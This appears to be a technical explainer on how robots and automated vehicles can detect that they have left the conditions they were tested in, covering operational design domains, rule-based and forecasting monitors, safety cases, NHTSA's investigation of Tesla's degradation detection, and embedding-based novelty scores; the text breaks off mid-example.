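# Detecting when a deployed embodied AI system has moved outside its evaluated environment

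## What it means to leave the evaluated environment

An embodied AI system is a robot, vehicle or drone controlled by a learned model, called the policy. The policy turns observations, mostly camera images, into actions such as wheel speeds or arm movements. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes both camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "bring the blue box".

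Before an embodied AI system works near people, its makers test it. They have it do its job many times in chosen places and lighting, with chosen objects and people, and count the failures. Those conditions, along with the tasks, hardware and software version, make up the evaluated environment. The system can leave that environment when it moves somewhere else or when its surroundings change, and someone then has to work out whether the test results still apply.

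In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from an IEEE working group, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) expect autonomous systems to leave their evaluated environments in ordinary use. They set a research goal that the system itself should determine how far the new conditions have weakened or invalidated its original verification (the process of establishing that it meets its requirements) and warn its users accordingly.

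### What a safety result claims

A safety result covers one version of a system, on stated tasks, under a sample of conditions.

The version matters because a policy is a particular set of learned numbers. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released policies in simulation for *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, and every score they report belongs to one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with one fixed set of run-time settings. If someone retrains the model or changes the settings, the score still describes the old system.

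The task needs a written definition of success, which is harder to write than it seems. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes three members of the research team watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two judged the attempt a failure and one judged it a success.

The same paper reports a possible effect of changed conditions in a test where two robot arms folded T-shirts from a fixed set of starting arrangements. On four of those arrangements, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs (a run is one attempt at a task from start to end). After the lab was reorganised, the team set up the same four arrangements and ran the same policy eight more times. It failed all eight runs, although it had never failed before on two of the four arrangements. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suspect a shift in conditions,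 and they note that changes in sunlight, background or object placement can hurt a policy's performance without being obvious to a person.

In an invented example, the makers of a one-armed, wheeled fetch-and-carry robot test it in a warehouse with a dry concrete floor, bright lamps over nearly all the aisles, and trained staff who know to keep clear of it. The robot does well, and a hospital then buys it to carry supplies between wards, where the floors are polished, the corridors are dim, and the people in its way include patients who are slow, unsteady or confused.

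Suppose the robot hit no one in 300 warehouse test runs. If the true chance of a collision were 1% per run, 300 clean runs would occur only about 5% of the time, so the makers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. This calculation makes the generous assumption that the runs are independent. The claim also applies only to runs with the same mix of conditions as the tests. If only 10 of the 300 runs took place in dim aisles, the direct evidence about dim light rules out only collision rates above about 26%, at the same confidence level. A hospital night shift is dim throughout, so the test result can be much weaker evidence of safety there even if the tests included every individual condition the robot meets.

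### Two questions

Whether the setting has changed and whether the earlier evaluation result still holds are separate questions that are easy to confuse. An answer to one is only weak evidence about the other.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes environmental changes that worsen a robot's performance from those that don't, using the example of a drone that navigates by camera. If the drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, a differently painted room should not set off an alarm, but a room with more obstacles should. Let C(D) be the policy's average cost over environments of kind D, where the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1 and measures how badly it went, for instance how close the drone came to an obstacle. The paper counts new environments D′ as out-of-distribution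 only if C(D′) > C(D).

Out-of-distribution (OOD) normally means unlike the data on which a model was trained or a monitor was fitted, whatever the effect on performance. Farid and colleagues instead define it by a rise in the robot's average cost above its level in the training environments. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants, but it compares against the training environments, whereas a safety result should compare against the tested ones. An average can also hide rare, severe failures. For example, a hospital with wide, empty corridors might lower the robot's average cost while making a rare but bad collision with a frail patient more likely.

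For the invented robot, what the cameras record and whether the warehouse result survives combine in four ways:

| | Warehouse result still holds | Warehouse result no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Images look clearly different** | New wallpaper in a corridor | Lights so low that the robot detects a walking frame too late |
| **Images look much the same** | A new floor cleaner that leaves the grip as it was | A freshly polished floor, on which the robot needs far more room to stop |

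A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm. One that reacts only to how the images look will handle the low lights and the floor cleaner correctly, but it will raise a false alarm about the wallpaper. It will also miss the polished floor, because a little extra shine in a camera image is poor evidence about grip. That miss is the dangerous error, since halving the grip doubles the stopping distance when grip is what limits braking. False alarms do harm more slowly, by stopping the robot unnecessarily until the staff want the monitor switched off.

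### Three regions, none of them the evaluated environment

Engineers already have several ways to define the conditions in which a learned system should work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) puts three of them on one diagram and tests its scheme on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

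The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system is specified to work. The term comes from the car industry, whose definition, as quoted by Leahy and colleagues, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and road features. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition for a single machine-learning component. Because the ODD is written down, a fairly simple program can check parts of it. The ODD works best in highly structured surroundings, such as roads. Leahy and colleagues point out that people's homes vary in other ways, and a hospital ward surely does too.

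The training distribution is the population of situations from which the training data came, but this definition doesn't set a precise boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and tested it on increasingly bright versions of the photographs. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. They argue that deciding at which step the photographs left the training distribution is a subjective choice, and that only the training data themselves are unambiguously inside it.

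Their alternative is the model scope, the set of inputs that the model handles correctly. In symbols it is {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's output for input x and Ω(x) is the right answer. A robot rarely has a single right action, so for a policy "correct" has to mean "acceptable", and Dario and colleagues loosen the definition in much the same way. Each model has its own scope, so retraining a policy changes its scope even if the building and the training data stay the same. Nobody can write down a model's scope, because that would require the right answer for every possible input.

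*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes a shift in the data from a model's "domain of competence". It adds that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when nothing has shifted, because a finite training set contains few examples of them.

The three regions overlap but do not match. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input (generalisation) or wrong about a familiar one. Dario and colleagues say they draw the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD for clarity. This greatly simplifies their own data, in which only about 64% of the initial 12,212 training images lay inside the ODD they had specified.

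*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in a newer sense, for an input that fails to produce, inside the network, the features on which the network's output is known to depend. The output for such an input could still happen to be correct. The older sense is more direct for judging safety because it refers to whether the model gets things right.

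So why can't one of these regions stand in for the evaluated environment?

If the invented robot's operational design domain (ODD) is "indoors, on level floors, with artificial light", the hospital meets every condition. This shows that the makers meant the robot to work in such a place, but nobody has tried it there yet. An ODD can be much wider than the range of conditions tested, or narrower if the testers deliberately took the robot outside the ODD.

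Training data fail as a substitute for a different reason. The robot's policy might have been trained on thousands of hours of hospital video, including many examples of polished corridors and drip stands, without anyone having measured the robot's collision rate in a hospital. This distinction is easy to miss in machine learning because researchers commonly assume that their test data come from the same distribution as their training data. That assumption is reasonable when both are random halves of one set of photographs, but much less so when a robot is trained in one set of buildings and safety-tested in another.

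Everyone would like to know model scope, but tests only sample it. If a policy fails 3 of 100 test runs, its scope doesn't cover even the whole evaluated environment. The scope probably also includes many places where no one has tested the policy, but no one knows which ones.

The evaluated environment is a matter of history: which runs took place, where, with what machine, and who was around.

### Kinds of change

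*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by their effect on a policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the initial camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once. This scheme is good for designing tests, but someone investigating a failure in a hospital will also want to sort changes by cause. Six causes account for most changes.

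Changes in appearance, such as different lighting or wall colour, blur, and sensor noise, alter the images the system receives but not the correct action. This is called covariate shift. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images and which then flies at night.

**Content and meaning.** The scene contains new kinds of objects, such as a drip stand or a wheelchair, or familiar objects in unusual arrangements, such as a trolley parked across a doorway. Dario and colleagues call this a semantic shift, but in the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, "semantic" refers to the wording of the instruction.

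**Physical dynamics.** The same action now has a different effect, because the floor is slippery or the box is heavy. The polished floor is an example. Gao and colleagues have two categories for such changes, "Hidden Scene" (surface friction, temperature) and "Hidden Object" (mass, friction, fragility), and define both as unobserved changes that affect behaviour. Their first real-robot benchmark tested 13 of the taxonomy's 22 categories, but neither of these two.

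The people around a robot can differ from those in its evaluation. Trained warehouse staff step aside, for example, but patients may not. The taxonomy has no category for bystanders because it covers tabletop manipulation. Leahy and colleagues come closer when they suggest widening "environment" to include ethical, legal and social circumstances. In their healthcare example, recognising that a patient needs help is a very different problem from deciding how to explain that help and win the patient's consent. The number of people matters too. Sinha and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians, where each person may look ordinary but the mix has still changed.

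**Task.** The hospital asks the robot to hand a cup to someone in bed, but all its tests involved putting boxes on shelves. In 885 trials on that first benchmark, Gao and colleagues found that three open VLAs performed poorly under most kinds of change. The models generally performed better under purely visual changes, except a moved camera, than under changes that required new behaviour.

**The system itself** can change while the building stays the same. Brakes wear, a technician remounts a camera a few degrees off, or an update replaces the policy, and the machine is no longer the one that passed the tests. The taxonomy classes a moved camera as "visual" because it alters the images, but the cause is in the hardware, and it lowers success rates far more than a change of lighting does. GR00T-N1.7, one of the policies that Wang and colleagues ran, succeeded in 97.9% of unmodified runs, 94.9%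 with changed lighting, 64.4% with a changed camera and 38.4% with changes to the robot. (Wang and colleagues describe these last changes as changes to the robot's appearance or embodiment; *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which uses the same set of modified tasks, describes them as changes to its initial configuration.) The policy in that second paper lost 1.6 percentage points under changed lighting and 78.8 when the camera moved, which left it succeeding 9.8% of the time.

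These figures come from simulation and count completed tasks, so they don't measure safety directly. A robot that fails by standing still may be quite safe, while one that finishes every delivery may hit a patient on the way.

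## Recording the tested conditions and checking them during operation

A machine can compare its current conditions with its evaluated environment only if someone has recorded that environment. Makers of automated vehicles usually already have an operational design domain (ODD) document, which is a good template for this record. But the ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in, which may differ from the conditions it was tested in.

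### How engineers write an ODD

The most familiar definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International that also sets out the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. It defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", whether or not the system has been tested in them.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, adds that the SAE wording leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. To fix this, Shakeri starts from a larger set, the operational domain, which covers all the physical surroundings in which vehicles drive, including terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic. An ODD is the part of that domain in which a particular system should work safely, so it changes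 whenever the makers alter the system's sensors or design.

ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying an operational design domain (ODD), provides an ordered list of attributes such as road type and snowfall. The list is labelled an ODD taxonomy, but Shakeri points out that it classifies the operational domain. In practice, every maker gets the same attributes to consider but must still work out which conditions its own system is designed for.

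A road taxonomy also covers only some of the conditions that matter in a hospital. It will prompt the robot's makers to think about light, but probably not about floor polish or people with drip stands. The European aviation agency's ODD covers a single machine-learning component. A delivery drone might have one for the network that finds the landing pad, but it would not cover whether the whole drone can land in a crosswind.

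An ODD is usually broader than the tests for two further reasons. The first is that it consists of ranges. "Artificial light above 100 lux" (lux is the unit for how much light falls on a surface) includes infinitely many light levels, and the testers will have tried only a few. The second is that an ODD leaves some conditions out. Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption" for reading an ODD specification, under which any attribute it doesn't mention can take any value. For example, a specification that doesn't mention road type allows every type of road. Under this assumption, the invented robot's ODD ("indoors, on level floors, with artificial light") permits wet floors and crowds of confused patients because it doesn't mention them.

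### What a usable record holds

The record of tested conditions should describe what happened in enough detail for a stranger to tell whether a new situation resembles it. For the invented robot, it might look like this:

| Field | What to write down | Entry for the warehouse tests |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Building, and the routes the robot drove | One warehouse, 40 aisles |
| Light | Lux at the camera, glare, flicker | 300–500 lux in 290 runs, 20–40 lux in 10 |
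| Floor | Material, slope, wetness, measured grip | Level, dry concrete |
| Sensors and mounting | Model, height, angle, date of calibration | Two cameras, 1.1 m up, tilted 10° down |
| Software | Policy checkpoint, settings, monitor version | Checkpoint 14, top speed 1.5 m/s |
| Task | Instruction, load, definition of success | Put boxes of 2–15 kg on shelves |
| People | Who, how many, how mobile, what they know about the robot | Trained staff, at most three in view |
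| Runs | Number of runs and failures in each combination | 300 runs, no collisions |

People tend to get the last row wrong because a total is much easier to report than a breakdown. "300 runs in light from 20 to 500 lux" is true of these tests, but it doesn't show how few runs were in dim light or that none were between 40 and 300 lux.

The breakdown matters because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Suppose the hospital's engineers sort light into four levels, from bright to night lamps only, and floors into four kinds (bare concrete in the basement, dry vinyl, polished vinyl and wet vinyl). They sort the people nearby into five categories (nobody, staff, patients walking unaided, patients with frames or wheelchairs, and porters pushing a bed). With three load weights and four tasks, that makes 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 960 combinations for one robot with one version of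 its software.

The warehouse tests included two of the light levels, one floor, two kinds of human company (generously counting hospital staff as trained), three loads and one task. They therefore covered at most 2 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 12 combinations, or 1.25% of the total, and all 12 are in the hospital's basement.

Testing every combination in the grid is impractical. The warehouse tests had 300 clean runs in total, and doing that many for each combination would take 288,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that is about five and a half years of continuous driving.

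Engineers need far fewer runs if the conditions don't interact much. In this example, 25 well-chosen runs are enough to test every pair of values (say, wet vinyl and a heavy load) together at least once. But one collision-free run per pair provides almost no evidence about rare collisions. The runs may also miss a dangerous combination of three conditions, such as a dim corridor, a polished floor and a slow patient. Testers therefore have to decide which combinations to treat as equivalent, and they should record their reasons because a later reader may have grounds to disagree.

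### A monitor made of rules

The simplest runtime monitor measures some of these conditions and compares them with limits. Shakeri gives a formal definition. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the attributes and D₁, …, Dₙ the sets of values that they can take. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification, Spec, is a finite list of statements that each compare one attribute with a value, joined by "and" and "not". Shakeri's example is a car that may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. At each moment the car's sensors measure a value for every attribute, and these values together make up the current operational domain (COD). ODD monitoring means working out whether the specification is true of those values:

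COD ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(COD) = true

A car travelling at 50 km/h on an empty motorway satisfies all three statements. If someone climbs out of a broken-down vehicle ahead, the second statement becomes false and the car is outside its ODD, although its speed and the road have not changed.

For the hospital robot, one cycle of such a monitor could run as follows:

1. The monitor collects a reading for each attribute. Light comes from a small light meter, location from the robot's map, load from the current that the wheel motors draw, and the software version from a digital fingerprint of the policy file.
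2. It marks any attribute without a fresh reading as unknown. For an attribute that matters to safety, "unknown" has to lead to the same response as "outside", since otherwise a broken light meter would switch off the light limit.
3. It allows for measurement error. If the lower limit is 100 lux and the meter can be wrong by 15%, the monitor must treat any reading below 115 lux as a possible violation.
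4. It evaluates the rules.
5. For readings that flicker, it waits until a violation has lasted for, say, half a second before it raises an alarm.

Steps 3 and 5 are engineering additions to the formal definition. Shakeri leaves measurement error and rules about duration to future work, and notes that methods for measuring the attributes are still largely unstandardised.

Checking each attribute separately can miss untested combinations. Suppose the testers had the robot carry heavy boxes only in bright aisles and drove it through the dim aisles empty. A heavy load in dim light would then satisfy both the load limit and the light limit, though nobody had tested it. A statement in the formal language, such as "not (dim and heavy)", can exclude this combination, but for this purpose it is easier to have the monitor look up the current combination in the record and report how many runs the testers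 made there. If the count is zero, the warehouse result provides no direct evidence about that combination, though it may still be safe.

Somebody also has to choose the attributes and their limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this by working backwards from an accident. Their system is automated valet parking, where the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it finds a space by itself. They start with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, trace the events that lead to it, and list the conditions that affect each event. For example, the angle of the sun affects how well the car detects a person, and a wet surface affects braking. They then give each condition a unit and a set of bands. Rain counts as heavy at 0.77 cm per hour or more, and the worst of five fog classes starts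 where visibility drops below 60 metres.

This is better than copying attributes from a standard because it gives a reason for including each one. For the hospital robot, it would trace hitting a patient back to stopping too late, and stopping too late back to floor grip, which the robot's one-line ODD omits.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then refine the limits with decision trees, which learn a chain of yes-or-no splits from simulated runs. This step is riskier because some of the published rules contradict each other. In certain conditions of light, fog and sun, one rule puts the car outside its ODD at any speed above 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside at speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain figure is at most 1.84. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is therefore classed as both outside and inside its ODD.

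The paper's list of units gives fog as visibility in metres. If the rules use the same unit, a second oddity is that two of those for fast driving in heavier rain put the car inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is higher. A quirk in the sample of simulated runs may explain this. A safety engineer should review learned limits before a machine enforces them.

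During operation, their method produces a probability instead of a plain "inside" or "outside". It feeds live readings into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. If the car's sensors detect rain, the network sets the weather variable to "rainy" and recalculates the confidence in the car's object detector. This handles borderline conditions better than a hard limit of 100 lux, for example, which would treat 99 and 101 lux differently even though they are almost the same. But many of the initial probabilities come from experts' judgement, so a confidence of 0.93 can look much more exact than it is. A hard limit is also easier for a ward manager to understand and challenge.

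The limits described so far are fixed, but a robot's abilities change as its parts wear out. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier proposal by Colwell and colleagues, the "restricted operational domain". Health monitors check the vehicle's parts, and a manager program uses their results to narrow the ODD. Another monitor then checks whether the vehicle is inside the narrower domain. If one of the hospital robot's two cameras failed, the manager program might raise the minimum light level from 100 to 250 lux, and a corridor that was bright enough before the failure could then be outside the domain.

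Nolte and colleagues argue that a vehicle needs to check its individual parts and also model how each one contributes to what the vehicle can do. A message that a robot's left camera has failed is of little use unless the system relates that camera to the distance at which the robot can detect a walking frame.

### Warning before the limit

A warning issued only when the system leaves its tested conditions may come too late to help, particularly if the response involves a person. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes forecasting these exits for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others.

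They put the ODD variables at time t into one list, Gₜ. It covers the road environment, the behaviour of the driving system (its speed, for instance) and the state of the vehicle (such as tyre pressure). Let 𝒢 be the set of permitted values and Dₜ all the data up to time t. The system calculates the probability that the variables will lie outside the permitted set k steps from now, and compares it with two thresholds:

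- if Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ) is above the higher threshold, it gives a critical warning
- otherwise, if the probability is above the lower threshold, it gives a standard warning.

In the paper's example, the forecast reaches five seconds ahead, in ten half-second steps. Ríos Insua and colleagues say the forecast should reach at least as far as the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer. A hospital robot has no driver, so its forecast would have to cover the time the robot needs to stop or the time a nurse needs to reach it.

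To make the forecast they use a state space model, which separates the true value of a variable from the noisy reading. The simplest version assumes that the true value Fₜ wanders at random:

Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ and Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

Here Vₜ is the error in the reading and Wₜ is the random change since the last step.

The hospital robot's lower limit is 100 lux. If Wₜ has a standard deviation of 5 lux and Vₜ has one of 4 lux, the model's forecast for a reading ten steps (five seconds) ahead has a standard deviation of about 17 lux once the model has reached a steady state. The probability that this reading will be below 100 lux is roughly 0.1% if the light is now at 150 lux, about 11% at 120 lux and about 38% at 105 lux. With thresholds of 10% and 40%, the robot would give its standard warning at about 121 lux and its critical warning at about 104 lux.

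This simple model is weak because it doesn't account for trends. Suppose the robot is driving into a dark wing and the light is falling by 6 lux every half-second. From 150 lux it will reach 90 in five seconds, but the model still gives a probability of about 0.1% because it treats each fall as random variation. Adding a trend to the model would help. So would using the map, because a robot with a recorded light level for the next corridor hardly needs to forecast it. Ríos Insua and colleagues note that physics can predict some variables, such as position, but they use probabilistic models throughout to keep the method general.

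They also suggest a warning for sudden change, given when the latest reading was very unlikely according to the previous forecast. Their formula calculates how probable it was that the variables would be larger in size than the values the vehicle then measured. Taken literally, this catches only surprisingly large readings, so it would miss all the lamps in a corridor failing at once. Measuring each variable as its distance from the forecast solves the problem.

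The paper tests its methods on a simulated case, not with real sensors. Forecasting also can't correct a monitor's wrong readings, because it extrapolates a false light level just as smoothly as a true one.

### The argument that the check works

A maker who relies on a monitor has to show that it works. This belongs in the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) lays out such an argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The operational design domain in its example includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall.

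The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Loba and colleagues accept that exits will happen however well the makers plan, because nobody can fully specify the open road in advance. Three claims support the top one:

- the truck determines the values of its ODD attributes correctly
- it classifies an exit as an exit
- an exit, once classified, triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping.

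The claim about values then divides into one claim per attribute, here road type and snowfall. The third claim was missing from the general template that the example starts with. The paper adds it while fitting the template to the trucks, and says that a gap like this should lead the makers to repair the template too. People could easily overlook this claim, because a team that has worked for months on detecting exits may assume that something happens afterwards.

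Each claim depends on the one before it, so their failure rates accumulate. If a truck measures the conditions correctly in 95% of exits from its tested conditions, classifies 99% of those as exits, and responds properly in 98% of the remaining cases, it handles about 92% of exits correctly. In a rule-based monitor, most of the risk is in measuring the conditions. Classification is easy, because the computer only has to compare a correct number with a limit.

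For that reason, Loba and colleagues suggest monitoring the measurement claim once the trucks are on the road. They propose a safety performance indicator, a number that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In this case, it is the rate at which trucks fail to detect heavy snowfall. If the rate rises above its threshold, the makers find out why, and may then adjust the threshold, narrow the ODD or fit different sensors. Another indicator measures how often a minimal risk manoeuvre, once triggered, brings the truck to a safe state.

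The snowfall indicator can't be measured from the truck's own alarm log, however, because a missed snowfall produces no alarm. Somebody has to learn about the snow from a weather station, a second sensor or a person watching the video. Without such an outside source, the measured miss rate will be zero even if the monitor misses every snowfall, and the safety case will look stronger than it should.

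The paper's example doesn't claim that the limits in the ODD lie within the conditions the makers tested. A hospital using this argument for its robot would need to add that claim, because otherwise the robot could measure and classify its conditions perfectly and still keep working in a corridor for which there is no evidence. The hospital could use a light meter to support the claim about light, but the claim about floor grip would be hard to support because no equally simple meter can measure grip before the wheels reach a slippery patch.

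### Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation into Tesla concerns the measurement claim. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone to monitor the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Because the driver is the fallback, a warning is useful only if it leaves them enough time to look up, understand the problem and brake.

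The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether this software works. It opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The agency will also analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

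NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 as a smaller preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, prompted by four crashes. It described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (CarComplaints.com), a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in one of the crashes, and the other three involved Model 3s. By March 2026 the focus had shifted from driving to monitoring, and NHTSA described the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

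The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says "would have", which is stronger than the regulator's wording. Even on that reading, the update would not have affected the other six crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

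Some of this is well established. FSD uses only cameras, the crashes happened, and Tesla itself produced the figure of three in nine. NHTSA reports that in the crashes it has reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

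NHTSA calls the software failure an "alleged defect" and had not ruled on it when it wrote to Tesla in July 2026. Nobody has proven that an earlier warning would have prevented any particular crash. The miss rate can't be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD encountered glare or fog and warned the driver in time. There may also have been more than nine crashes, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

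In its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for figures that would settle much of this, with a deadline of 12 August 2026. It requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the degradation detection, and the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks how long the system takes to detect an obscured view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and which visibility conditions it cannot detect. Any maker of a runtime monitor could usefully answer the same questions before selling the product.

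Some of NHTSA's questions concern the pressure to reduce false alarms. The agency asks for details of every change since April 2023 meant to prevent needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because a correct detection does little good if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

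The letter also concerns the ODD, though it doesn't use the term. It lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla writes that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and in another Musk writes that it "can operate in all conditions". If these statements were used as a specification, a rule-based monitor would have no visibility limit to enforce. A driver who believes them also has less reason to expect a warning.

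### When the monitor shares the sensor

Software can detect many cases of poor visibility from camera images alone, because direct sun turns part of the image white and fog lowers the contrast. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 investor call that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results.

An image of a dust cloud hiding a stationary car can look almost the same as an image of dust with no car behind it. The driving software then fails to detect the car, and the monitor, which uses the same image, has little evidence that anything is missing. Because the two failures tend to occur together, the monitor's average miss rate across all conditions will understate how often it misses when the driver most needs a warning.

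A second sensor of a different kind can break this link. Radar passes through dust and fog much better than visible light, so a radar echo from an object that the cameras don't show is a strong reason for an alarm, although a second sensor also adds some false alarms of its own. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented the nine crashes.

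For the hospital robot, a separate light meter costs very little and keeps working when glare overwhelms the cameras. It won't detect a greasy fingerprint on a camera lens, though, because the fingerprint doesn't change the light in the corridor. The hospital could detect this by fixing printed markers to the walls at known places on the robot's map. If the robot passes a marker and its camera fails to find it, the monitor has evidence about the camera that doesn't depend on estimating image quality from the images themselves.

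## Scoring how unfamiliar the sensor data are

A rule-based monitor checks only the conditions that someone thought to list. The warehouse team had no reason to write a rule about drip stands, so their robot could enter a ward full of them without breaking any rule. A novelty score covers part of this gap by measuring how much the current sensor data differ from a reference set. The engineers only have to supply the reference set, such as recordings from the tests.

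### Simple image properties

The scores that need the least computation don't use a neural network. Dario and colleagues compute the brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy and amount of edges in their runway images. Entropy usually means how evenly the pixels are spread over the possible brightness levels, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels at level i. It is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 for one that uses all 256 levels equally.

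The method has four steps:

1. Compute the four properties for every training image.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property.
3. Use the curve to set a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ for each property j, which cut off the most extreme values (the outer 1%, for instance).
4. In operation, flag an image x if any property qⱼ(x) is below lⱼ or above uⱼ.

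Computing the four numbers takes a few passes over the pixels, and a nurse can understand an alarm that means "too dark". But the numbers give almost no information about what is in the picture. If someone mounted the hospital robot's camera upside down, all four would stay the same. Like separate ODD limits, the method also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

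Most other scores start from an embedding, the list of numbers (often several hundred) into which a neural network called an encoder turns an image. Similar images should get similar lists. Let z = E(x) be the embedding of the new image and R the reference set. A common measure of familiarity is the cosine similarity to the best match, where cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

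s(x) = max over r in R of z·E(r) / (‖z‖ ‖E(r)‖)

A low value means that nothing in the reference set resembles the new image. The same method works with ordinary distance, where the best match has the smallest value.

With 100,000 reference images and 512 numbers per embedding, scoring each new image takes about 51 million multiplications, which is little work for a processor that can run a modern policy. A robot with a weaker computer can use a summary of the reference set. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine scores on robot arms in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* One of them, adapted from earlier work, keeps only the directions in which the embeddings vary most, groups the reduced embeddings into 64 clusters, and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre.

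The main weakness of nearest-neighbour scores is that a single match is enough to make an image look familiar. The 10 dim runs in the warehouse would make a dim corridor look familiar, though they provide little evidence about safety in dim light. Counting how many separate test runs contain a close match would be more informative.

Mahalanobis distance compares the new embedding with the reference set as a whole. Let μ be the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Then

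D(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This is the distance from the mean, measured in units of the reference data's spread in that direction. A small step in a direction where the reference data hardly vary can therefore produce a higher score than a large step where they vary a lot.

The two scores can disagree. Take four reference embeddings with two numbers each: (2, 5), (10, 5), (6, 4) and (6, 6). Their mean is (6, 5). The first number has a variance of (16 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4 = 8 and the second a variance of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the two don't vary together. For any point (a, b), then,

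D² = (a − 6)²/8 + (b − 5)²/0.5

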